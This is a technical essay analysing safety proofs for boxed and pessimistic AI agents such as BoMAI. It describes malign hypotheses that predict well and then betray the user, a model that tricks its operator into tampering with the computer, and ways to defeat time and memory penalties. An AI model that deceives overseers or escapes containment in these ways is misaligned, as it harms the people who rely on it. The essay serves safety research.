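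With longer lists of hypotheses, the weight may not even settle on the closest one. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) tested standard Bayesian regression on simple artificial data. All the models assumed that the noise was the same everywhere, but about half the points lay exactly on the true line and the rest were noisy. Although one of the simpler models contained the correct line, the weight moved to more and more complicated models as the sample grew, and these predicted worse and worse.

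They trace this to what they call hypercompression. An average of several bad models can predict better than the best single model, and Bayes' rule then gives more weight to the models in that average. The lever example is a small case of this, since the average of A and B gives the left lever exactly 70%. BoMAI is especially exposed because it plans with one model, and that model might predict well only in combination with others that BoMAI ignores.

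Grünwald and van Ommen propose slowing the learning by raising each model's probability for the data to a power below 1 before updating. In the lever example, this restores the betting argument if the power is about 1/15 or less. At 1/15, the agent learns from fifteen pulls what it would otherwise learn from one. They also give a method for choosing the power from the data. Slower learning doesn't help with the right lever, because the agent still gets to A eventually.

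### Can a slightly wrong model be benign?

To be benign, a model's rewards must exactly match some real-world feature that doesn't depend on what the agent's actions change outside the room.

Cohen and colleagues define a feature as any function from the state of the world to a number between 0 and 1, even an unnatural one. A model whose reward differs slightly from the operator's can therefore still qualify if the room contains the right kind of randomness. Suppose the operator approves a certain message 70% of the time and the model predicts 71%. If a sensor in the room glitches at random one time in 30, then "the operator approved or the sensor glitched" has a probability of exactly 71%, which matches the model's prediction.

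The same trick also lets in dangerous models. For example, the memory-cell model predicts a high reward for tricking the operator into tampering with the computer. The computer is in the room and stores a record of the agent's actions, so we can define a feature that combines this record with random noise in the room and comes out high exactly as often as the memory-cell model predicts. This feature depends only on things inside the room, so the memory-cell model technically counts as benign, even though an agent that plans with it would still try to trick the operator. Taken literally, the definition excludes almost nothing if the room is noisy enough.

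In 2019, a commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* came close to this problem by asking whether features are "dense", meaning that there is always another feature arbitrarily close to the intended one. Cohen replied that there are only finitely many short English sentences. That answer suited an earlier version of the proof, which took into account how briefly a feature could be described. The later definition doesn't limit description length, though it probably should.

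It also needs some tolerance for error. One could require that, for every plan, the model's expected reward is within ε of the value that some natural, benign feature would give. The agent's chosen plan would then be within 2ε of the best plan for that feature. The agent might still give up some of the reward available in the room for influence outside, but never more than 2ε. However, this requirement covers every plan, while BoMAI's learning theorems guarantee accuracy only for the policies that BoMAI and its mentor actually follow.

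#### Careless models can be smaller than the truth

The Space Requirements Assumption, that non-benign models need more memory than the true environment, applies only to models that are accurate over the entire future. A model that forever rounds 70.1% to 70% doesn't meet that condition, because enough data would distinguish the two. But a model can meet it by predicting accurately for the actions BoMAI takes and less accurately for everything else, which may save memory.

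One commenter described a model of this kind that predicts correctly for any action the human mentor might take. For other actions, it predicts zero reward unless the action serves the model's own aims. It could get BoMAI to take any action that served those aims, as long as the action was at least as good as the mentor's best. It would also need less computation, because it wouldn't have to predict what the rejected actions do. Cohen replied that if the model selects actions by their effects outside the room, it has to compute those effects, so the assumption excludes it, and that if it selects them some other way, it is harmless.

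He added that only computation along BoMAI's actual policy counted, so skipping other predictions did not lower a model's penalty. That was true of the version under discussion, which penalized computing time, but the version Cohen and colleagues published in 2021 penalizes the length of the work tape. The true model needs a tape long enough for the most demanding plan anyone could try. A model that skips predictions about plans BoMAI doesn't follow needs a tape long enough only for the plans it does. The assumption holds only if tracking the outside world adds more tape than skipping those predictions saves.

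Another commenter worried about rough models in particular. To predict the operator, a model must represent what the operator expects to happen after leaving the room. A rough model could reuse this representation as its model of the outside world, so little would have to be added to make it non-benign. Cohen accepted that some reuse was possible but doubted that an operator would imagine everything that matters for later episodes. His answer is more convincing for precise models than for rough ones, which can leave out most of those details anyway.

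If the true environment μ is missing, the proof no longer works as written. The model may never become accurate over the whole future. If every model in the class is smaller than μ, the guarantee that the most likely one "uses no more memory than μ" rules out none of them.

### What the pessimistic agent loses

A model can predict zero reward forever after an event E, as μ_E does for the pessimistic agent, only if it can recognize E.

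Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant with two valves. Opening either valve alone is routine, but opening the second while the first is open causes an explosion. The first valve may have been open for hours, and the display doesn't show its position. Suppose also that the agent's models use only the last ten steps of history. (The agent that Veness and colleagues built has a similar limit, because its context trees have a fixed depth.) Those steps don't reveal whether the first valve is open unless someone opened it recently. A model could predict zero reward whenever the second valve opens, but the first routine opening would earn a reward and refute that model. After that, no remaining model predicts zero reward for the explosion, and the agent treats opening the second valve as safe, however close β is to 1.

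A restricted class may lack the test for E, but remembering that E has happened is easier than recognizing it. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards are never zero, so even a model with a short memory can use a zero on the previous step as a signal to keep predicting zero.

A corollary of the theorem may also fail when the class is restricted. It states that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take. Here E is the event that the agent takes an action to which the mentor's policy gives zero probability. The corollary holds only if a program that stays within the time and memory limits can check whether E has happened. For a human mentor, the program would need something close to an exact model of the person.

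The safety theorem can still hold when every model in the class is wrong about the world, provided at least one of them gives the data positive probability. Suppose the class has N models, and every model has a copy in the class that gives zero reward after E and starts with at least c times the original's weight. As with μ and μ_E, the ratio of their weights stays fixed until E happens. Some model always has at least 1/N of the total weight, so its copy has at least c/N. (If that model is itself such a copy, it already has at least 1/N.) If 1 − β is less than c/N, there is therefore always a copy in the top set, and the agent never causes E itself. With c = 0.1, β must be above 0.9999 for 1,000 models and above 0.9999999 for a million.

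So for a small, finite class, a designer could replace the assumption of realizability with a rule for adding copies. The designer would still need to include a test for every event that matters, and the agent might be much less useful. Cohen and Hutter do assume that the true world is in the class when they prove that the agent eventually matches its mentor and stops asking for help. Without that assumption, a very pessimistic agent might keep asking forever.

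### The case for simple classes

Leaving hypotheses out also has an advantage, because it can exclude malign ones. A malign hypothesis has to contain a reasoner, and models that look back only ten steps, or have only a few bits of memory, are too simple to contain one. If every hypothesis in the class is this simple, p(malign) is zero.

But p(true) is also zero, so the ratio p(malign)/p(true) is no longer informative. Safety then depends on how badly the closest model can be wrong about things the agent hasn't tried. These errors are at least accidental. In the 2019 discussion, Cohen considered a period in which BoMAI's model was still inaccurate, and he thought it could be dangerous only by being confused, as a self-driving car can be. He couldn't think of a dangerous model that was likely to be the leading one during that period, though he didn't put much weight on this because it had taken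 him months to notice the memory-cell problem. Accidental errors can still be serious. Model A has no aims, but it would lead the agent to destroy the machine in the lever example.

A hypothesis class of intermediate richness may be worse than either extreme. If it contains simulated reasoners but not the true world, p(malign) is positive while p(true) is zero. Cohen made a related point in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He thought a learner could safely save effort by skipping obviously wrong hypotheses, but if it also skipped plausible ones, malign hypotheses could become a problem again and the learner would be noticeably less intelligent.

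Useful agents will probably be in this middle range. To work with people, an agent has to predict them, and people reason, so a hypothesis class too limited to contain a reasoner can't contain a good model of the operator. Such a class could still be enough for a thermostat or a simple game, but hardly anyone worries about malign hypotheses in those cases.

### The best predictions available in k steps

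Wei Dai, commenting on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, pointed out that an ordinary computer seems to need exponential time to simulate quantum physics. Under a penalty on computing time, BoMAI might therefore not use the true model for an extremely long time. Until then, some faster approximation would have the most weight, and a proof about the true model would establish little about that period. Cohen suggested a way to keep the BoMAI proof without waiting for the agent to use the exact true model.

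Cohen's reply, which he labelled "Epistemic status: shady", was to allow only hypotheses that make each prediction within a fixed number k of computing steps. Among these, one comes closest to the true probabilities in KL divergence. He proposed treating its predictions as if they were the objective probabilities, because an agent limited to k steps can't use any finer structure in the world. The proof would then hold with this predictor in place of μ. BoMAI would become benign much sooner, but it would be less intelligent. Cohen thought that a limit above what a human brain computes would still leave it intelligent enough to be practical.

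The lever example seems to contradict this, because its closest model doesn't behave like the truth. But that class lacked mixtures of its models, which classes of k-step predictors nearly always contain. To predict with the average of A and B, a program can toss a coin and run one of them, which takes barely longer than running A alone. If a class contains all such mixtures at every step, the betting argument works again for the closest hypothesis. If some other hypothesis gained on it on average, mixing in a little of that hypothesis would bring it closer to the truth, so it wouldn't have been the closest. Cohen's intuition is therefore roughly right on this point. The linear models in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment did not include mixtures of one another, which is why an average could beat them all.

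The rest of the proof is harder to repair. The true environment is benign because of how the room is built, but nothing similar applies to the best k-step predictor, which might be a reasoner with its own aims. Restating the Space Requirements Assumption for this predictor would mean assuming that it is benign.

Dai gave a reason to expect that it might not be, using the example of a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that would get the robot to another star would have to solve many unforeseen problems, so it would probably be a general intelligence with a reason to travel. A list of all the solutions it eventually found would also work, but could be much longer than the program that found them. Similarly, the shortest fast program for predicting a person might be an intelligence that looks for shortcuts for its own reasons.

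Christiano explained this in terms of program length. Suppose the laws of physics take n bits to write down and a fast, reasonably accurate approximation takes N bits, where N is much larger. A learner that simply searches through programs has to specify all N bits, but simulated scientists need only about n, because they can work out the physics and then derive the approximation themselves. If n were 1,000 and N were 2,000, a prior that halves with each bit would initially give the scientists about 10³⁰⁰ times as much weight as the approximation written out directly.

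Cohen accepted part of this, but argued that the most useful algorithms people have found are short. If one of them can do the scientists' work, he reasoned, a program that only predicts should be shorter than one that predicts and also plans a false prediction. Christiano asked for an example of a search method that no reasoner could beat on both speed and length, but Cohen didn't have a specific one in mind. Cohen also said that with a sufficiently cautious penalty on computing time, a mistake in his argument would make BoMAI useless but not dangerous. The next section looks at whether such penalties work.

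### Two approximations can disagree forever

The choice of programming language determines which programs are short, so it affects p(malign)/p(true), c_E and every other quantity that depends on prior weights. The usual defence is that the choice stops mattering with enough data, because universal priors based on different languages end up making the same predictions.

Neth (2023) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that defenders of the universal prior can appeal to convergence or to computability, but have trouble appealing to both. When critics object that the prior is incomputable, defenders reply that it has computable approximations, but these do not always converge with one another.

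For any computable predictor P, Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which P never gives the next bit a probability above 50%. A second predictor, Q, can start with half its weight on P and half on a program for exactly this sequence. Each bit then at least doubles the program's weight relative to the weight on P, so after ten bits Q gives every further bit a probability of more than 99.9%. P and Q therefore never converge, even though they receive the same data. By Sterkenburg's observation about computable predictors, both can still be described as approximations of the universal prior.

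This sequence is contrived, and two approximations that both include the truth would converge. But a practical class leaves out the truth, so its users can't rely on this convergence. Someone in the environment with a copy of the predictor and a faster computer could also produce such a sequence on purpose. Two teams could build agents from the same theory, give them the same unlimited experience and still end up with different predictions. Each team would have to check a safety argument for the particular approximation it used.

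### Hypotheses that leave things open

Kosoy addresses the case where the true world is not among the hypotheses by changing what counts as a hypothesis. In the ordinary Bayesian setting, a hypothesis gives a probability for every possible observation. In her theory, infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can specify one part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is 0" can be true even if the odd-numbered bits come from a process that no computer could model. The agent judges each plan by its worst case over the distributions in the set.

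For the lever machine, a hypothesis could be that the left lever pays at least 60% of the time, with no claim about the right one. This is true but far from complete. In the worst case, the right lever never pays, so an agent using this hypothesis would stay with the left one. In the chemical plant, a hypothesis could be that familiar sequences of operations earn the usual rewards. Everything else would be open, including the explosion, so the agent would have a reason to avoid the explosion even without a test for it. Partial descriptions also tend to be shorter than complete ones, so a true partial hypothesis could start with much more weight than the full truth.

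In an exchange in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* about how to interpret a successful predictor, one commenter expected the simplest good predictor that fits on a computer to reason about which parts of reality matter and concentrate on those. That wouldn't mean reality itself works that way. Kosoy replied that the learner should instead arrive at an infra-Bayesian hypothesis that covers only the parts of reality that the learner has the computing resources to model.

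This weakens realizability considerably, since the truth only has to be inside one of the sets, but it doesn't remove the malign hypotheses. A single probability distribution is a set with one member, so every ordinary hypothesis is still available unless the designer excludes it, including Model A with its false prediction about the right lever. If such a hypothesis has enough weight, it can still outweigh the cautious ones until someone tests it. A commenter in the same discussion was fairly uncertain whether infra-Bayesianism could handle the true world's absence from the hypotheses in the way the safety argument needs. Kosoy was more optimistic, but said she couldn't yet fully specify the right prior over these hypotheses, and thought that doing so would be most of the way to building a general AI.

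## Do limits on time or memory keep malign hypotheses out?

A learner that runs on a real computer has to favour hypotheses it has the resources to run. Penalising hypotheses for computing time may not keep malign ones out. The penalty counts against the many malign hypotheses that are short programs simulating entire universes, but benign hypotheses also take time to run, and a reasoner inside a malign hypothesis may be good at saving time.

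### One bit for every doubling

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which favours the fastest way of producing the data over the shortest. In *The New AI* (2003), he bases it on the postulate that everything no method can compute within t steps should have a total prior probability at most inversely proportional to t. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a variant that is easy to write down. It gives the data x the weight

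S(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p) / (number of steps p takes to output x),

summed over all programs p that output x. An extra bit of length halves a program's contribution, and so does a doubling of its running time. Up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's original differs only in counting every bit of length twice.

This penalty is mild. A program that runs for 10¹⁰⁰ steps loses only 332 bits, or about 42 bytes, compared with one that finishes in a single step. That is far less than the uncertainty in Xu's guess of 10 to 1,000 bytes for specifying a universe with purposeful inhabitants. A malign hypothesis that takes twice as long as an honest one loses one bit. Filan and colleagues prove that as the data grow, slow programs stop mattering if their running time grows faster than that of the fastest program, but a program that is always slower by the same factor keeps its share of the weight.

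Under the speed prior, the true hypothesis also loses weight as the data get longer, because its program has to run for longer. This happens even if it never makes a mistake. Schmidhuber had already noted in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) that infinite futures have probability zero under this prior. The three safety proofs need a true hypothesis with positive weight over an unlimited future, which the speed prior can't provide.

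The speed prior still predicts well on average. Filan and colleagues consider data whose probabilities a program can estimate, to within a constant factor, in polynomial time. Over n predictions, the expected loss of their variant of the speed prior is at most 2D + 2√(LD) higher than that of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. Here L is the latter predictor's expected loss, and D grows no faster than the logarithm of n. If the data are deterministic, L is zero and the number of mistakes grows at most logarithmically. The comparable limit for the universal prior doesn't grow with n.

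The speed prior is itself slow to compute. Filan and colleagues show that their variant takes at most doubly exponential time and Schmidhuber's takes at most exponential time, and that neither can be computed in polynomial time.

In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen explained why he had not used one of these priors. A learner that averages over all hypotheses can do well with a speed prior even though the truth has zero weight. A learner that uses only its MAP model can do well if the truth has positive weight, but as far as Cohen could tell, it fails with a speed prior. BoMAI uses only its MAP model, so he needed a penalty that would apply to the true model only once.

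### BoMAI's first penalty and the lookup table

In the 2019 versions of BoMAI that penalized time, each world-model had an allowance of computing steps per episode. The prior multiplied the model's weight by a factor λ (β in the paper), below 1, for every step in that allowance. This penalty doesn't grow with the number of episodes, so the true world-model keeps a positive weight. The penalty is also much harsher than the speed prior's. With λ at 0.999, a model that needs 10¹⁵ steps per episode loses about 1.4 trillion bits, and doubling the steps doubles the loss.

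Cohen and colleagues wanted this penalty to eliminate the memory-cell model, which has to simulate what happens outside the room after the episode. To slow that simulation, they added an antechamber where, with some fixed probability, the operator had to take an amnesia-causing drug before leaving. A model that simulates the outside world in advance has to guess whether the operator will remember the episode, and a wrong guess wastes computation. If the probability is one half and each wrong guess wastes at least 100 steps, the model wastes at least 50 steps per episode on average. The honest model avoids this waste because it can simulate the outside world once the operator has or hasn't taken the drug. With a small enough λ, the wasted steps outweigh any advantage the memory-cell model has from being shorter.

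Christiano found a way around the penalty. In the version Cohen first posted, the rest of a model's weight depended on the length of the shortest program that printed a description of its Turing machine, and the penalty didn't count that program's running time. Suppose the intended model of physics needs at least 10¹⁵ steps per episode and λ is below 0.999. The penalty then divides its weight by at least e^(10¹²). But a program could run the same physics in advance for the first N episodes, covering every possible sequence of actions and observations, and print a machine with all the answers in a lookup table. That machine would need far fewer steps during an episode. The program that prints it would be longer than the intended model's program by only a constant plus the number of bits needed to specify N.

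By Christiano's estimate, the time penalty would have no effect until N exceeded BB(10¹²). BB(k), the busy beaver function, is roughly the largest number that a k-bit program can print before it stops. It grows faster than any computable function, so no one could ever run that many episodes. The theorem still held in the limit, but over any feasible number of episodes, BoMAI would choose its model without regard to how much computation the model needed. Christiano thought malign hypotheses would probably take over before the penalty had any effect. Cohen put the chance at about one in five, which he considered high enough to concede the point.

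He first suggested also penalising the program that prints the machine, at one twentieth of the rate. The revised paper based a model's weight on the number of states in the machine itself, so a larger lookup table lowered the weight. The version published in 2020 replaced the time penalty with a memory penalty and no longer needed the antechamber. However, the argument about time continued well beyond the lookup table, and it applies to any learner that favours fast hypotheses.

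### Is betrayal always slower?

Cohen's main argument compared two algorithms. Algorithm A predicts the operator efficiently. Algorithm B simulates aliens who decide to run A. It then runs A, but at some point it also computes when to betray the user and does so. B does everything A does and more, so it is slower, and a penalty on time should favour A.

Dai replied that B could still be the shorter program, as in the example of the stranded robot. Cohen could make λ small enough for speed to outweigh the difference in length, but the exact simulation of physics would then be penalized too heavily for its running time. If λ is close enough to 1 for the exact simulation to win in a reasonable time, B's extra running time hardly matters and the comparison depends mainly on length.

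This table illustrates the problem with invented figures. The last three columns give each hypothesis's total in bits, which is its length plus a penalty for the number of steps it is allowed in one episode. The hypothesis with the lowest total has the most weight.

| Hypothesis | Length (bits) | Steps per episode | Total at 10⁻¹⁰ bits per step | Total at 10⁻⁶ bits per step | Total at 0.01 bits per step |
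|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact physics | 1,000 | 10¹² | 1,100 | 1,001,000 | about 10¹⁰ |
| Fast approximation, written out | 10,000 | 10⁶ | 10,000 | 10,001 | 20,000 |
| Reasoner that finds the approximation and later betrays the user | 3,000 | 2 × 10⁶ | 3,000 | 3,002 | 23,000 |

Exact physics has the most weight when the time penalty is below about 2 × 10⁻⁹ bits per step, the malign reasoner when it is between that and about 0.007 bits, and the honest approximation when it is higher. A λ of 0.999, which sounds severe, gives a penalty of about 0.0014 bits per step, so the malign reasoner has the most weight. A λ of 0.9, which Cohen suggested in the discussion, gives a penalty of 0.15 bits and favours the honest approximation.

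With a penalty of 0.01 bits per step, exact physics starts about ten billion bits behind. The million bytes in Xu's example contain only eight million bits, so exact physics could not catch up even with a model that predicts every bit at random. A designer who chooses this penalty relies on honest approximations for the agent's whole useful life.

Dai then noticed that making λ smaller only delays the problem. BoMAI penalizes a model's computation time once, while the evidence for a more accurate model accumulates with every episode. BoMAI therefore gradually moves to slower and more accurate models, and a malign reasoner might be the top-ranked model at any stage. Cohen answered that the penalty only had to outweigh differences in length between equally accurate models, and that the theorem shows that a single λ works for all such models. This answers Dai's worry about the limit, but another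 participant pointed out that the theorem still allows simulated aliens to cause trouble any finite number of times.

### Can a reasoner run at full speed?

How harsh the penalty must be depends on how much slower B is. Cohen was 75% confident that a predictor would be drastically slower if it came from life evolving inside a simulated universe. He was 97% confident that running it on a virtual machine, a computer simulated by another program, would at least double its running time. He saw this as an example of the principle that more general systems are worse at any particular task.

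Christiano didn't think there had to be any slowdown. If every hypothesis is a program for the same universal machine, the simulated aliens could write their predictor in that machine's language and hand control to it. They would need a way out of their simulation, but this might add very little to the hypothesis's length. One bug in the program that simulates their physics could be enough, like the bugs that let hackers run their own code on someone else's computer. The only extra computation would be simulating the aliens themselves, which Christiano thought probably ruled out huge civilizations but not a few simple scientists.

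BoMAI's first prior might even have allowed for that computation. Besides its allowance for each episode, every model had a stock of extra steps it could use at any time without a penalty, and the theorem required this stock to be large. Scientists who did most of their thinking once, at the beginning, could have used these extra steps.

Dai pointed out that Christiano's trick depends on the machine. For example, the programming language C has no built-in way to run text as code at the speed of an ordinary C program. BoMAI's world-models have a similar restriction. Each is a separate Turing machine with fixed rules, so a reasoner that invents a new predictor can only simulate it using those rules. Christiano was happy to give up full-speed execution if that helped with safety.

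But a reasoner could have the most important part of the predictor built in. Suppose 99% of the predictor's steps are in one inner loop, and simulating a step takes 100 times as long as running it directly. A reasoner that simulates every step is 100 times slower than the predictor, but one with the loop built in is only about twice as slow. A class of all possible programs contains reasoners with every possible loop built in, and the prior gives the faster ones more weight, so nobody has to plan this.

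Cohen replied that every built-in routine makes the reasoner's program longer. If everything is built in, the result is the predictor with a betrayal added, which is longer than the predictor alone. He asked for an example of a loop that would cause trouble, but nobody in the discussion gave one. His argument covers reasoners with nothing built in, which are very slow, and reasoners with everything built in, which are too long. It doesn't exclude a reasoner in between that is short and fast enough, like the one in the table.

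### Is there a setting that is both safe and useful?

When λ is extremely small, the leading model saves time by copying random bits to its output, so BoMAI is harmless but useless. As λ increases, BoMAI uses better models and becomes more capable, but at some point a malign reasoner might become the leading model. Dai asked whether BoMAI could become useful before then, for example by being able to explain how to build a safe AI without BoMAI's restrictions. He knew of no argument that it could. Even if a suitable range of λ existed, finding it by trial and error would be dangerous.

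Cohen suggested starting with a λ that is certainly safe and increasing it slowly. Dai replied that one would still have to know where to stop. In the table's example, the operators would see an equally capable agent below and above 0.007 bits per step, because the honest approximation and the reasoner make the same predictions until the betrayal.

Cohen had another idea, which he said needed more thought. The designers would keep λ safely small but remove the useless fast models by excluding every model that uses fewer than s steps per episode. They would then raise s gradually until the agent performed at a human level. He assumed that a malign model takes at least some constant factor longer than an honest model with the same simulation of the world, so a small increase in s should not put the malign model ahead of the honest one.

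Suppose s reaches two million steps in the example. The honest approximation can still qualify by adding a million idle steps, but it then takes as long as the reasoner, which is 7,000 bits shorter. An honest model that used those extra steps to predict better could win, but only after its better predictions had made up the 7,000-bit difference. The proposal therefore needs a long enough wait at each level, and the designers would have to know how long that is.

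### Charging for memory instead

The memory penalty in the published version of BoMAI avoids one of the difficulties Dai raised. Given enough time, an ordinary computer can simulate quantum physics exactly with a modest amount of memory, so the true model is much less of an outlier when the prior penalizes memory.

A lookup table built into a machine's rules takes up no tape, so the designer also has to penalize the size of the machine. Simulated reasoners are a more serious problem. Because memory used between episodes is not penalized, a simulated civilization could do its reasoning then and leave a small predictor on the work tape for the next episode. The intuition behind the Space Requirements Assumption, that modelling the outside world takes extra memory, does not obviously apply to such a model.

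Cohen and colleagues did look for evidence on a simpler claim, that larger environments need models with more memory. They used the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simple control tasks for testing learning programs. For each task, they picked the smallest neural network that scored above the median. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and the size of the environment by how many numbers describe its state. They left out tasks in which the agent sees raw pixels.

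| Environment | State dimension | Network width |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| CartPole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Tasks with larger states clearly tend to have wider networks, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. But Pendulum has a larger state than MountainCarContinuous and a smaller network, and Walker2d's network is no wider than Acrobot's. The two BipedalWalker tasks have states of the same size, yet the network for the harder one is four times as wide. Width seems to depend on task difficulty as well as state size. The rows for Walker2d and Ant may contain errors, because Gym's standard versions have 17 and 111 state dimensions. Using those dimensions with the same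 widths lowers the correlation to about 0.85.

These networks are also poor stand-ins for world-models because they choose actions, and an agent can choose well without being able to predict everything in its environment. Programmers picked the widths, and because they were competing for high scores, they had little reason to find the smallest network that works. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They suggest next comparing environments where one contains everything in the other and more, as the whole world contains the room. Even that comparison would not test a malign model that saves memory by predicting some things badly.

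### Can the smallest circuit be deceptive?

Christiano thought that the only good arguments for a computing penalty applied in the limit where running time counts and simplicity doesn't. He had already posed a version of that case in *Open question* (2018), where he asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be an optimization daemon. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates without loops, so it needs separate gates each time an instruction repeats. A short program that does a lot of computation therefore becomes a large circuit.

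Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task would not contain a daemon. If a daemon uses some of its gates to work out whether it should predict well, and concludes that it should, a smaller circuit could leave out those gates and just predict well. This is Cohen's argument about algorithms A and B without the complication of program length. It is hard to turn into a proof, because the daemon's reasoning might be mixed up with the useful computation or even encrypted. A smaller circuit could exist even if there were no efficient way to construct it from the daemon.

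Dai raised a different problem, using human evolution as an example. The smallest circuit that reproduces successfully in a certain range of environments would probably pursue useful subgoals directly, such as eating tasty food and making friends. It would keep pursuing them in new environments where they no longer helped. Christiano agreed that this was important, but his argument covers only daemons that perform well in order to get something else, such as survival. He thought daemons whose goals just happen to lead to good performance were more likely but easier to deal with, because testers can look for failures in a wider range of situations without facing an opponent that is waiting for a chance to defect.

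Some tasks involve simulating a reasoner. One commenter imagined a circuit that predicts what Christiano would say after thinking for n steps, for any n up to some maximum. The obvious circuit simulates every step and selects the answer at step n. A smaller circuit leaves out the selector and always gives the answer at the last step. It passes every test if the simulated Christiano chooses not to use the extra time on any question that might be part of the training. On other questions, he can use that time to give a different answer.

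Christiano expected that any theorem would have to exclude problems that contain reasoners. Such a theorem would not cover the main case for BoMAI, because BoMAI's world-model has to predict a human operator.

A later counterexample, by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, doesn't need a reasoner in the task. Suppose a circuit has to solve many problems of the form "classify this image, given these labelled examples". With enough different problems, a table of answers becomes larger than a general learning procedure, so the smallest circuit may contain a learner that searches for a model to fit each set of examples. The models it finds don't have to be as small as possible, even though the circuit is. If the learner's search favours simple models, it could find a malign one for some of the problems. All the problems together can count as a single task, and the smallest circuit for that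 task would then sometimes behave deceptively.

The argument assumes that learning is the most efficient way to solve the problems and that the learner finds a malign model for at least one of them. Critics doubted the first assumption. People train image classifiers because they don't know how to write good ones directly, but the smallest circuit might already contain the right heuristics, without having to search for them. BoMAI's situation is closer to Hubinger's example than to a single fixed task, because its operator can set a new problem in every episode.

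In a later comment on *Open question*, Christiano called Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing negative answer. He still had some hope for penalties on computation, because the malign model in the counterexample comes from the search inside the circuit, and the search for the smallest circuit may not be at fault. If searching with such a penalty were safe and worked as well as other methods, the inner learner could use it too, provided that the people judging its predictions understood why the method was safer and preferred its results. Christiano thought it was "totally unclear" whether this could be repeated, with each learner using the same precautions as the one that produced it.

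## What is lost when only a few hypotheses are sampled?

The pessimistic agent and the conservative imitator stay safe even with malign hypotheses in the top set if at least one hypothesis in that set gives a dangerous action zero value (for the agent) or a very low probability (for the imitator). That hypothesis may have very little weight, so an agent that samples only a few hypotheses can easily miss it.

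### The odds of missing μ_E

Suppose μ_E, the copy of the true environment that gives no reward after event E, has a posterior weight of 0.001. The agent can't evaluate all its hypotheses, so it draws ten at random, with probabilities equal to their weights. The chance that μ_E is among them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. To include μ_E with 95% probability, the agent needs about 3,000 draws.

An agent that draws a new sample at every step needs that sample to include μ_E whenever an action that causes E looks attractive. To have a 95% chance of including μ_E in every one of a million such steps, the agent needs about 17,000 draws per step. An agent that keeps one sample for life avoids this repeated risk, but if that sample lacks μ_E, the agent will never have it.

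The agent also has to keep every hypothesis it draws. If μ_E comes up once in a sample of 3,000, its share is about 0.0003, and a top set built from these shares with β = 0.999 could exclude it again.

Cohen and Hutter avoid these problems because their agent doesn't build its top set by sampling.

### A smaller set that is still safe

The safety half of the pessimism proof needs less than the whole top set. It needs only μ_E, which is always in the set while its weight is above 1 − β. The following rule is therefore sufficient:

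The agent keeps every hypothesis with a posterior weight above 1 − β and plans for the worst case among them. It defers to the mentor if no hypothesis exceeds that threshold or if the best worst-case value is zero.

On one reading of Cohen and Hutter's proof, the bound on the probability of causing E stays the same, and with β = 0.999 the agent has to keep fewer than 1,000 hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter do not state this as a theorem.

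If the agent has found only some of the hypotheses and rescales their weights to add up to 1, it overestimates each weight and keeps more hypotheses than it needs. As with the full top set, including extra hypotheses doesn't make the agent less safe; the serious error is never finding μ_E.

The rule may make the agent useless, though. If the posterior is spread over millions of similar hypotheses, each may have a weight of 0.001 or less, and the agent then defers at every step. Cohen and Hutter's proof that the agent eventually stops asking for help would need reworking, because it relies on a top set that always covers more than β of the weight.

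### Finding the hypotheses

If the agent could draw from the exact posterior, about 10,000 draws would give it a 95% chance of finding every hypothesis with a weight above 0.001. That is a manageable number, but nobody has a practical way to draw from the exact posterior over a rich class of programs.

Cohen and Hutter's algorithm starts with the hypotheses that have the most prior weight and multiplies each one's weight by the probability it assigned to the data. The algorithm can't stop while an unexamined hypothesis might still overtake the ones it has kept, and any unexamined hypothesis might have predicted all the data with certainty. Suppose the data include 100 tosses of a fair coin, to which the true hypothesis assigns a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the prior halves with every bit of program length, the algorithm must examine programs up to 100 bits longer than the true one, of which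 there are roughly 2¹⁰⁰ times as many, before it can establish that the true one belongs in the set.

Practical learners usually start with one hypothesis and keep changing it to predict better. A search like this might find μ, but nothing would favor moving on to μ_E, which is longer and makes the same predictions until E happens. A designer could add the zero-reward copies by hand, but only for events they can describe.

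In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy suggested a more direct search, in which the designer trains a second model to make the opposite of each prediction, then compares how quickly the two models train or how large their parameters become. A pessimistic agent could likewise search for a model that fits all the data but predicts zero reward for the plan the agent is considering. One such search could find what random draws would find only after thousands of attempts. But a flexible network can probably learn to predict disaster after almost any action, so without a good estimate of how plausible the second model is, the agent would ask for help with everything.

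### How many questions would the agent have to ask?

Even an agent that could consider every hypothesis might have to ask for help far too often. Christiano described a difficult case in the same discussion. The agent faces N decisions and has N hypotheses, only one of them correct, about a human who always acts predictably. On one decision, all the bad hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single bad hypothesis differs from the rest and is wrong.

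A hypothesis that disagrees with all the others is nearly always wrong, but it is right on the one decision that matters most. The agent doesn't know which decision that is, so it has to ask every time a hypothesis disagrees with the rest, until the catastrophic decision has passed. With 1,000 hypotheses, this can take 1,000 questions. If every question eliminated half of the remaining hypotheses, ten questions would be enough.

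In this case, the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/p(true), and Christiano thought p(true) was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴) for a real person. Cohen agreed with the conclusion and said the bound he had proved was even worse.

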